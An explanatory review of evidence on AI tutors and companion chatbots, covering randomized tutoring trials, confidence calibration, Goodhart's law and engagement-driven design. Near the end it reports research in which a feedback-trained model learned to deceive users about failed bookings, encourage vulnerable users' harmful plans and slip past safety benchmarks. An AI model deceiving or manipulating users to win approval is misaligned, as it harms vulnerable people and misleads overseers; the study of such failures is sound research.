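Someone whose chatbot use was 1 SD more intense would have wellbeing about 0.02 SD lower through reduced contact. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the link between chatbots and lower wellbeing, but the part it did not explain was about three times as large, at −0.06. That part fell just short of statistical significance, which does not mean it was zero.

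A bigger problem is that this calculation takes chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing all from the second survey, so it can't show which changed first. A man who became depressed in the spring might have stopped seeing his friends and then turned to a chatbot, and the numbers would look the same. A third survey halfway through the year would let researchers check whether heavier chatbot use came before the drop in time with other people, and whether that drop came before the decline in wellbeing.

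The withdrawal experiment is better evidence that AI can displace human company, because the researchers randomly chose who had to go without AI. But most of the participants wanted help with tasks. A similar experiment with willing companion users would test whether the same is true for them. Researchers would have to exclude people in crisis and check on the others during the break, because some may have nobody else to talk to.

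## Trials of AI tutors and what they measure in students

Taking the AI away is also the basic way to test an AI tutor. When a student does her homework with a tutor, her marks reflect what she can do with its help, and they can rise even if she learns nothing. A test taken without the AI measures what she can do herself.

An AI tutor can raise students' homework scores without improving their results on exams they take without it. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports on students learning to write mathematical proofs. Researchers randomly assigned 75 students to get early access to an AI support system and 78 to wait. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points. On a midterm without AI, the early group averaged 69.95 and the others 71.52. After adjustment for an earlier midterm, the early group scored 2.47 points lower, with a confidence interval from 5.60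 points lower to 0.66 points higher. The difference could be due to chance, but if the AI helped students with the exam at all, it probably helped by less than a point.

An unaided test can also mislead if it is given too soon. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006) had students read a passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it recalled more (81% against 75%), but a week later, those who had practised recalling it remembered more (56% against 42%). Students whose AI tutor explains everything again might similarly do well on a test that afternoon and badly on one the following week.

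Few trials of AI tutors test students a week or more later, and those that do tend to find smaller gains. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a single study session without AI raised test scores by 1.02 standard deviations. AI access added about a quarter of that amount, but this advantage faded. Students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules of the first test, so part of their early advantage may not have been learning. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a common design in which students practise until they get three answers in a row right. More students reached three in a row, but this alone did not improve their scores on a delayed test. The most encouraging delayed results came from building an AI tutor into that routine, but those gains were only marginally significant.

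### Higher marks in practice, lower marks in the exam

The best-known demonstration of the gap comes from a large high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes work with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classrooms. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes four 90-minute sessions. In each, the teacher lectured, students practised, and then they sat an exam on the same concepts without laptops, books or notes.

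The groups differed only in what they used during the practice period. One group used textbooks and class notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which had the same interface but followed teachers' hidden instructions to give hints instead of answers. GPT Tutor was also given the correct solutions to prevent mistakes.

GPT Base raised practice grades by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the textbook group. These percentages are relative to the textbook group's grades, so they are easier to compare with a made-up baseline of 30 points out of 100:

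| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 30 | 30 |
| GPT Base | 44 | 25 |
| GPT Tutor | 68 | 30 |

The exam results showed that GPT Base harmed students' learning and that GPT Tutor taught students no more than a textbook did, even though they solved more problems in practice. A company that tracked only practice scores would have wrongly concluded that both products worked and that GPT Tutor worked very well.

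In the chat logs, most users of GPT Base just asked for the answer, and it gave the right one only 51% of the time. Both facts may help explain the harm. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so students would copy fewer wrong answers. But students who copy a correct answer still skip the work of solving the problem, so a better model might not have prevented the harm.

Unrestricted access to an AI tutor doesn't always harm students. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students to study a textbook with no AI tutor, with a tutor they could use only after reading on their own, or with one they could use freely. The tutor raised scores on an unaided test by 0.23 SD, and students with free access did better than those with restricted access.

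Incentives may explain the contrast. In Turkey, practice problems counted towards students' grades, so copying an answer could immediately help their grades. Fischer and colleagues' students earned rewards for the exam, so they had a reason to use the tutor to understand the text. If this is right, a school could reduce the harm from an ordinary chatbot by not grading work students do with it. These trials didn't test that directly, and the two groups also differed in age, subject and country.

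### Eight weeks in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that mostly asks students questions. Teachers set each lesson's goals, wrote the opening prompts, put students in pairs on a shared device and led a class discussion afterwards. The classrooms averaged about 15 hours of use.

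Maths scores rose by 0.258 SD more in the classrooms that used Gemini than in the others, with a confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests, and scored them without knowing which classrooms had used Gemini. Lessons ended on 5 December 2025, and the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 10 December as the end of data collection, so the result could include material that students forgot over the holidays.

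Google says the gain equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This implies that students in low- and middle-income countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD a year. The same gain would equal much less time where students usually progress faster.

Google also gives a higher figure of 0.380 SD for students who completed the 12 hours it had asked for. That is roughly the overall gain divided by the 69% of students who got that far:

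0.258 / 0.69 = 0.37

Dividing in this way assumes the other 31% gained nothing from the hours they did complete. Google's separate estimate of 0.016 SD per hour would give only 0.19 SD for 12 hours, assuming each hour adds the same amount. The 0.258 figure depends on neither assumption, so it is the one to quote.

Students who were already good at maths gained most. The benefit was 0.195 SD larger for each SD that a student started above the average. Very roughly, that means a gain of 0.45 SD for a student who started one SD above average and 0.06 SD for a student who started one SD below. Google suspects that motivation and reading skills are part of the reason, and acknowledges that this pattern would widen gaps between students.

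### Two years in Tennessee

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested a setup closer to what most schools would buy. In each of 18 middle schools, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy's practice exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Students used them in the daily sessions that schools already ran for those who were behind in maths. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but doesn't give answers. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which in most schools already included some practice software.

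Over a school year, the programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 SD, or 0.08 SD in the second year alone. Oreopoulos and Low estimate 0.14 SD for a student who took part for the whole of the second year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, chose to "anchor on" the 0.14 SD estimate. That estimate is legitimate, but it comes from the better of the two years and will be too high if students kept some of their gains after leaving the sessions.

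The AI may have contributed little to these gains. Students gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice, which is within the range of 0.005 to 0.009 estimated by an earlier study of Khan Academy without an AI tutor. In the second year, 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

| What students' messages contained | Share |
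|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Little effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to maths | 9.3% |

Bare answers aren't necessarily a bad sign, because a tutor that keeps asking questions will get short replies. But students seldom started a conversation about what confused them. In January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to open by itself shortly after the page loaded. There was no detectable change in students' messages, so the extra click was apparently not the obstacle. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way".

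### Gains at 19 universities and in British schools

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed the AI tools, and scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Most of the scores came from supervised paper exams, where students could not have used AI to answer the questions.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found a similar benefit of 0.33 SD for British teenagers who revised science with an AI tutor called Medly instead of revising as usual. This result is less reliable because 31% of the students who took the first test missed the second, with a higher share missing it in the control group (33%) than in the Medly group (28%).

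| Trial | Students | How they used the AI | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | High school, Turkey | Freely during practice | Exam the same day | 17% lower |
| Google | Junior secondary, Sierra Leone | In pairs, in lessons led by a teacher | Independent test within days | +0.26 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Middle school, Tennessee | When they chose to, during maths practice | School district's regular test | +0.06 SD a year |
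| *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* | 19 universities | In ways their instructor had designed | Mostly supervised exams | +0.32 SD |
| *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* | GCSE science, Britain | For revision | Test marks | +0.33 SD |

### What could explain the different results

Some of the differences between trials may be due to chance. The confidence intervals for Sierra Leone and Tennessee overlap, since the first starts at 0.03 SD and the second reaches about 0.13 SD. The two estimates differ by 0.20 SD, with a standard error of around 0.12, so chance alone could have produced the gap. Chance is less likely to explain why GPT Base lowered exam grades while the tools at the 19 universities raised them.

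The overall benefit in Sierra Leone was four times as large as in Tennessee, partly because students spent more hours using the software. They averaged about 15 hours with Gemini in one term, while the Tennessee estimates imply about 9 hours of Khan Academy practice in a year. Per hour, the benefit in Sierra Leone was about twice as large. Even the per-hour comparison overstates Khanmigo's benefit, because students weren't talking to it for most of those 9 hours.

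Teacher involvement is the explanation that fits best. Teachers in Sierra Leone built lessons around Gemini, and instructors at the 19 universities designed their own tools, whereas students in Tennessee had to decide for themselves whether to ask for help. But none of these trials randomised teacher involvement. In Sierra Leone, the Gemini classrooms also got pair work and a structured discussion, which can help students learn without any AI. Google gave the teachers in both groups the same training, which rules out better training as the cause, but the teachers in the other classrooms were not told to use the new lesson format. A third group doing the same paired lessons with a textbook would show how much Gemini itself added.

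A tutor's effect also depends on what students would otherwise have had. Qualified teachers are scarce in rural Sierra Leone, so a tutor that explains fractions correctly could add a lot there. Many of the Tennessee control students already had adaptive maths software.

The trials in Sierra Leone and Britain both found benefits for teenagers, so age explains less than one might expect. Fischer and colleagues' results do fit the idea that adults can control how they use a tutor and teenagers can't. The length of a study and the version of the model also seem to matter little. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier research, found no significant differences by either, though it could easily have missed modest ones.

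Some of the gap between the two trials' results may also come from their tests. Half of the questions in the Sierra Leone test covered material from the weeks of the trial, whereas the Tennessee trial used the general maths test that the district gives every student. Students usually show larger gains on tests that stay close to the lessons. Final grades would be harder to interpret than either test, because they usually include homework that students can do with AI.

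*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* pooled 14 other studies, which gave a rough average effect of 0.19 SD. It also cites a median effect of 0.10 SD across 747 education trials with standardised tests. AI tutors look good by that comparison, although many of the AI studies were short and tested students soon afterwards.

### Confidence, motivation and other goals beyond scores

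Schools also hope that a good tutor will make students more confident, more interested and more willing to keep trying. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on human tutors and finds that the best ones, besides explaining, point out small successes, leave students some choices, get them to question their own reasoning and build a relationship with them. Trials need a separate measure for each goal that these practices serve.

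| Goal | Possible instrument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's ability | Self-efficacy items of the Motivated Strategies for Learning Questionnaire (MSLQ) | Students may be rating what they can do with the tutor |
| Intrinsic motivation | Interest and enjoyment items of the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory | Novelty raises the answers for a while |
| Monitoring one's own understanding | A confidence rating for each test answer, compared with the result | Takes extra time in the test |
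| Persistence | Time spent on a hard problem before giving up | Giving up is sometimes sensible |
| Belonging | Relatedness items of the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction Scale (BPNSS) | May cover the tutor but not the class |

**Confidence.** Academic self-efficacy is a student's belief that she can do a particular kind of schoolwork. It is narrower than self-esteem, since a student can like herself and still doubt that she can do algebra. The MSLQ measures it with eight items, including "I'm confident I can learn the basic concepts taught in this course". Researchers testing AI tutors more often ask students how much they think they learned, which is a judgement about the past, and the answers can be badly wrong. In the Turkish trial, Dolan reports, users of GPT Base wrongly thought they had learned as much as the textbook group, and users of GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done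 significantly better than that group. Knowledge at Wharton adds that even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

Students can show intrinsic motivation by continuing to work when nobody makes them. In a 1971 experiment, Edward Deci left people alone with puzzles and magazines and timed how long they kept working on the puzzles. A tutor's developers could run a similar test by offering students a few optional problems for no credit, without the AI.

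These trials offer little good evidence on motivation. Teachers in Sierra Leone said that students rushed to class for the Gemini sessions, but this is only the teachers' impression, and the students may have been drawn by the chance to use tablets and computers.

Exam scores can miss some of a tutor's benefits. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* (rojasc) compared two sections of a course, with 57 students in total. Exam results were similar, but students with AI studied differently and, in the instructor's words, "did the same for less". If students can learn as much in less time, they gain time for other things. But with only one section of each kind, the study can't separate the effect of AI from differences between the two groups of students.

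Students who monitor their understanding notice when they are lost and go back over the material. The Motivated Strategies for Learning Questionnaire (MSLQ) includes questions about this habit, but a student who never notices her mistakes can sincerely report that she always checks for them. Researchers can measure monitoring more accurately by recording what students do.

Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) studied 117 university students who wrote an essay and then revised it with ChatGPT, a human expert, a set of writing tools, or no help. Essays improved most with ChatGPT. Yet the ChatGPT group did not gain detectably more knowledge of the subject than the others, were no better at applying it to a new topic, and reported about the same intrinsic motivation. Activity logs showed that the groups differed in how they planned, checked and revised their work. Fan and colleagues warn of "metacognitive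 laziness", which means relying on the AI to plan the work and judge whether it is good enough.

Essays improved while knowledge stayed the same, which is solid evidence that one can improve without the other. "Laziness" is a slightly stronger claim than the logs support. A student who checks less because the AI is reliable may be using her time well. The habit becomes a problem when she has to write without help, and a second essay without AI a few weeks later would show whether she had lost any skill.

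Researchers can measure persistence by giving students a hard problem and timing how long they try before asking to move on. Time spent in the app can't replace this measure because it tracks use, not effort. It helps to include problems of varying difficulty, since a student who quickly gives up on an impossible one has judged it correctly. The large school trials did not report a measure like this. Future trials have good reason to include one, given the finding stated in the title of an April 2026 paper, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

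**Belonging.** A student may learn as much from an AI tutor as from a human one and still miss having a human tutor. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) studied the relationship between student and tutor. Each of 27 computer science students had two tutoring sessions by text chat, one with a tutor presented as human and one with a tutor presented as an AI, but the same person typed the replies in both.

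| What students rated | "Human" tutor (median) | "AI" tutor (median) | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for their autonomy | 29 | 27 | 36 |
| Feeling competent | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Relatedness to the tutor | 19 | 16 | 24 |
| Enjoyment | 11 | 10 | 12 |

None of the differences remained significant after a correction for testing four outcomes. The study had so few students that it could have missed a real difference, which seems most likely for relatedness. In interviews, 11 students questioned whether an AI could offer genuine care or connection. Others found the supposedly human tutor more stressful because they didn't want to make mistakes or ask too many questions in front of a person. A shy student might therefore ask an AI more questions but feel less cared for.

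The deception is the study's strength because it separates the label from the quality of the teaching, but it also means that nobody in the study talked to an actual AI. The tutor knew which role they were playing for the first ten participants, though the researchers found no clear change in the tutor's behaviour after they fixed this.

Vu and colleagues also removed the questions about other students from the relatedness scale, which made sense for a half-hour session. A school that uses an AI tutor all year should include them. Students could come to like the tutor more and their classmates less, much as the flattering AI in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial left people less satisfied with their friends. Carol Goodenow's 1993 Psychological Sense of School Membership scale would be a reasonable choice because it covers the whole school.

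### Scoring confidence together with skill

Suppose three students each take a 20-question maths test without AI at the start and end of a term. For each answer, they also say how likely it is to be right. Overconfidence is the difference between the two averages:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are right

| Student | Score, start → end | Confidence, start → end | Overconfidence, start → end |
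|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% → 60% | 60% → 80% | 0 → +20 points |
| Ben | 80% → 80% | 50% → 75% | −30 → −5 points |
| Chloe | 60% → 75% | 60% → 75% | 0 → 0 points |

All three students became more confident. A company that measured only confidence would rank Ben first and Chloe last, even though Chloe was the only one who learned any maths. Ana's tutor has probably harmed her, because she expects to get 16 answers right but will get 12, so she is likely to stop revising too early. Ben's skill hasn't changed either, but he had been underrating himself and may now choose a harder course that he can cope with. Whether extra confidence is good for a student depends on how it compares with her skill, so the two should be combined in one score.

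This makes the Turkish results look worse. Both GPT Base and GPT Tutor widened the gap between students' confidence and their skill. GPT Base lowered skill without changing confidence, while GPT Tutor raised confidence with no change in skill. A researcher who measured only confidence would have found no harm from GPT Base and a benefit from GPT Tutor. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* found the reverse error, since AI access raised students' test scores but not their assessment of what they knew.

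Average confidence leaves out something a good tutor could teach, which is knowing *which* answers are wrong. The Brier score, which also works for forecasts of one's own behaviour, captures this. If Ana states 80% for every question and gets 12 of 20 right, her score is

(12 × 0.2² + 8 × 0.8²) / 20 = 0.28

If she instead states 90% for the 12 she gets right and 30% for the 8 she gets wrong, it falls to

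(12 × 0.1² + 8 × 0.3²) / 20 = 0.04

Ana's maths is no better in the second case, but she now knows which eight topics to revise.

Calibration is a poor target on its own, because a student who expects to get 20% and gets 20% is perfectly calibrated but can't do the maths. A tutor could also close Ana's gap by discouraging her until she expected 60% again. A sensible rule for a product team is that unaided scores must rise and the average gap between confidence and skill must not widen. The team should average the size of each student's gap and ignore its direction. Otherwise, the gaps of a student who is 20 points overconfident and one who is 20 points underconfident would cancel out.

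The wording of the question matters as much as the formula. Asked "How confident are you in maths?", a student who has spent the term with an AI tutor may rate how well they do with the tutor's help. The same problem may affect the capability ratings in Anthropic's survey. "How many of these 20 problems could you solve now, on your own?" is harder to misread, and researchers can check the student's estimate against the test that follows.

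## Why engagement can rise while wellbeing falls

Recording engagement is much easier than running an unaided test or a follow-up questionnaire, and engagement is often a fair proxy for benefit because people tend to return to things that help them. Problems start when a team not only monitors engagement but also chooses designs or trains models to increase it.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

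In a 1975 work on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical patterns tend to break down once somebody uses them "for control purposes". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the remark in 1996 and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it a year later. People usually quote her version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

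*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can make a measure fail once it becomes a target, and all four could affect an AI companion.

| Variant | Why the proxy fails | With an AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also selects for whatever else raises them | Some of the most engaging replies are just cliffhangers |
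| Extremal | A relationship that holds in the usual range breaks down outside it | Users who chat for 30 minutes a day may be happier than those who chat for 10, but that is no guide to five hours |
| Causal | An intervention raises the proxy without affecting the goal | Notifications bring users back to conversations that are no better than before |
| Adversarial | Somebody with a different goal works on the proxy | A manager with a bonus for retention counts anyone who taps a notification as active |

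No team can avoid the regressional kind, because every imperfect measure contains some error. The causal kind is easy to overlook. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a model that scores answers may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by their scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

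### Choosing the most engaging of 16 replies

Suppose a companion drafts 16 replies to every message and sends the one that will keep the user talking longest. Across the drafts, engagement and benefit both follow a bell curve, and they correlate at 0.3. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 SD above the mean, so engagement rises by 1.77 SD. The expected gain in benefit is smaller:

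gain in benefit = correlation × gain in engagement = 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 SD

Engagement rises more than three times as much as benefit, but users still do better than they would with a draft picked at random. Now suppose the correlation is −0.3 for one user in ten, perhaps because the replies that keep these users talking also keep them brooding over a break-up. They lose 0.53 SD, and the average across all users is

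0.9 × 0.53 − 0.1 × 0.53 = 0.42 SD

The average still looks healthy. Choosing from 1,000 drafts would raise engagement by 3.24 SD and average benefit by 0.78 SD, while the loss for the unlucky tenth would grow to 0.97 SD. A team that looked only at averages would see steady progress. (These are SDs among drafts of a single reply, so a loss of 0.53 SD here is nothing like a loss of 0.53 SD in life satisfaction.)

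The assumption that a measure's errors follow a bell curve is optimistic. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the measure loses its usefulness only very slowly as selection gets stricter. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous values are still rare but much more common than under a bell curve, the highest scores come mostly from error. If the tail is thick enough, higher scores among the top options go with lower values of the goal, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the strong version of Goodhart's law. In the weak version, further selection is merely useless.

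They also give a rough limit for heavy-tailed errors. Keeping a smaller share of the options than this can be counterproductive:

smallest safe share = √(1 / correlation² − 1)

Sending one of 16 drafts keeps the top 6%, which would be safe only if engagement and wellbeing had a correlation of about 0.998. At a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives a share above 100%, so no selection would be safe. Engagement with companions could plausibly have heavy tails, since most chats last minutes and a few last all night. In the worst case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe, the most extreme errors occur where the goal, here wellbeing, is lowest. For example, if the loneliest users had the longest sessions, pursuing longer sessions could lower wellbeing without limit.

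### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers often use a surrogate, such as a blood test, in place of an outcome that takes years to observe. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats associated with cardiac death. The drug was approved after it reduced the arrhythmias, but in follow-up trials it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

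Researchers call this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen because a treatment may also affect the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate. In the simplest case the effects add up:

effect on wellbeing = effect on engagement × benefit per unit of engagement + effect by other routes

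Suppose the divorced man's companion used to end the evening by suggesting that he call a friend, and an update removes the suggestion. He now talks to the companion for 20 minutes longer, which raises his wellbeing by 0.04 SD, but he also makes fewer calls, which lowers it by 0.10 SD. His engagement has risen and his wellbeing has fallen by 0.06 SD, even though the extra engagement itself is good for him.

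An unmeasured common cause can make a proxy look better than it is. If people in good health have more energy for chatting and are also happier, chat time will correlate with happiness even if chatting has no effect on it. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) identifies such causes as a fundamental reason for the surrogate paradox and warns that even a strong correlation isn't enough to make a measure a good surrogate.

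*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule the paradox out. For an update to a companion, they would be:

- with either version, users who engage more do better
- the update raises engagement across the whole range of users, and not just on average
- among users with the same level of engagement, those with the update do at least as well as those without it

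A company can check the second condition from its logs, but the other two require data on wellbeing, so engagement data alone can never rule out the paradox. In the man's case, the third condition is the one that fails, because someone who talked to the old version for just as long would still be ringing their friends.

Some people can be harmed even if these checks show good results. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes cases in which a treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, and improving the surrogate worsens nobody's outcome, but the treatment still harms some people.

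### An impulsive and a reflective self

A host who sees his guests finish a bowl of crisps may refill it, even though some of them wish he would take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a similar example to introduce a mathematical model of online platforms. In the model, the platform's goal is to make its users happy, but it can observe only what they do.

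Users see a stream of items, such as posts or videos. With a companion, the items would be its replies. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the impulsive one acts first. With probability p, an item hooks the impulsive self and the user carries on automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self is still interested, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Until then an item is worth v on average. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever the user could be doing instead. This gives two formulas:

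average session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

average value to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the overrun. The overrun makes the session longer and the user worse off. If the total value would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and the user stays away.

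Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, raising it has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Average session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 items | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because the user quits | 0 |

Sessions are longest at the point where the product has become worthless to the user. If a team kept making the product more moreish, engagement would climb steadily until the user suddenly quit. Better content can produce equally long sessions. With no moreishness and q raised to 0.933, the average session is also 15 items long but is worth 7.5 to the user, so average session length can't distinguish the two products.

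Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging design isn't the best one for users, it must either be more moreish (it makes users want to keep going) or hold their interest for longer while giving them less value per item. In either case, more use can signal less value. A tutor that spends forty minutes on what a good diagram would explain in five is an example of the second. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, the most engaging design is close to the best one for users.

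Moreishness isn't always bad, because a joke can make people want more and also be worth hearing. Suppose that in the example above each extra 0.1 of moreishness also adds 0.04 to v. The value to the user then rises until p reaches 0.5 and falls afterwards, while sessions keep getting longer until p is almost 0.9. A team that pursues engagement could therefore increase the value to users for a year and then start to reduce it.

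Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking engagement against satisfaction surveys. If changes that lengthen sessions tend to lower satisfaction, the team should rely less on engagement. They also propose asking whether longer sessions are more satisfying than shorter ones, but that comparison can mislead. With p = 0.8 in the example, beyond about nine items, longer sessions are more worthwhile, because a very long session usually means that the reflective self was still interested. The team would find that its longest sessions were its best, even though moreishness had destroyed four-fifths of the product's value. Comparing satisfaction between users of the old and new designs avoids this mistake.

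The model makes two simplifying assumptions that matter for companions: that the reflective self can judge in advance what a visit will be worth, and that past use doesn't change how much people enjoy or crave later use. Kirk and colleagues' finding that wanting can grow while liking fades suggests that the second assumption is too optimistic.

### Outcomes that arrive months later

Even a team that measured wellbeing accurately would find it hard to train a model on the results. Suppose a user receives 30 replies a day for 90 days, and his life satisfaction rises by two points. Some of the 2,700 replies may have helped, others may have done harm, and he may also have found a new job. Working out which actions caused a delayed result is known as the credit assignment problem. If all the replies get equal credit, training reinforces the harmful replies as well as the helpful ones.

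Anderson and colleagues argue that the longer feedback is delayed, the sparser and noisier it becomes, so training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as approval or continued conversation. They cite a reported case in which a user in an increasingly grandiose conversation with a chatbot asked it for sanity checks and admitted to growing stress. The chatbot worked these messages into the story and carried on, and a model rewarded for each agreeable turn has no incentive to do otherwise.

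Testing whole versions of a product avoids the need to credit single replies, but it is slow. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference is

users per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (effect size)²

A test needs about 6,300 users in each group and three months to detect a gain of 0.05 SD in life satisfaction, whereas it needs only about 400 users in each group and perhaps a day to detect a gain of 0.2 SD in session length. A large company has enough users for either test, but in those three months it could finish dozens of engagement tests and change the product after each one.

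### Training a model on users' approval

This problem can arise even when a company doesn't care about engagement. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that training on human ratings encourages sycophancy whatever the developer's business model, because raters reward agreement. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how severe this sycophancy can become when the ratings come from users.

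They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model talked to these simulated users, received a thumbs up or thumbs down, and then went through training that made well-rated behaviour more likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- Users in therapy-like chats wanted support for things like drug use or theft, and the model learned to encourage them.
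- When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.
- Asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the therapy users independent-minded and a few gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to identify them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice.

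An idealised case shows the incentive. If 98% of users approve only of good advice and 2% approve only of harmful encouragement, a model that treats everyone well gets approval from 98%, and it can win over the rest only by identifying them and harming them. Here the training produced a separate, harmful way of treating vulnerable users, whereas in the example with 16 drafts they lost out because a single rule for choosing replies suited most people but not them.

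Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Scores often barely moved, and they didn't move at all when 2% of users were vulnerable. Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats but improved the benchmark scores, which could easily give a developer false reassurance. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it replaced one form of manipulation with another. The model stopped making false claims about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by questioning whether the weather was good enough for a trip to New York.

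The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers designed the vulnerable ones to reward harm. The results therefore show what training does with this feedback, not how common such feedback is. The models are also old and small, although Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its models as too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. Two years later, a model with 8 billion parameters learned to manipulate the simulated users who rated it, whether or not it did so deliberately. Williams and colleagues rewarded approval, not time spent, but rewarding a model for longer conversations would give it the same incentive to find users who respond to manipulation.

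### The case for trusting engagement

Defenders of engagement metrics can argue that using a product takes time people could spend on something else. A man who talks to a companion every evening for a year could have watched television or gone to bed, so his choice is some evidence that he values the conversations. Answering a questionnaire takes him little effort, and his answer may just be polite. He also knows things about his life that no questionnaire covers, and a company that discounts his choices in favour of its own idea of wellbeing is being paternalistic. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions do mean happier users if the impulsive self plays no part and content doesn't vary much in value.

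People also have to use a product to benefit from it. Low use is one plausible reason why Khanmigo added so little in Tennessee. A school that finds a tutor effective for the few students who use it would be right to want more students to use it. The case for increasing use is strongest when people barely use a product. It weakens once they use it regularly, because another hour may help less than the first or may cut into their sleep.

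Competition could protect users too, since people can leave a product that treats them badly. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company that decides, for each question from a non-paying user, whether to put advertising in the AI's answer. Advertising earns money immediately but makes users more likely to leave. Without it, users have a better experience, so more of them stay and eventually subscribe. The most profitable policy is to show advertising only when the immediate revenue exceeds the long-term value of leaving it out. That policy involves less advertising when the company values future revenue more or faces stronger competition. In simulations with 500 users, a company that always showed advertising earned more early on but ended up with fewer active users and subscribers.

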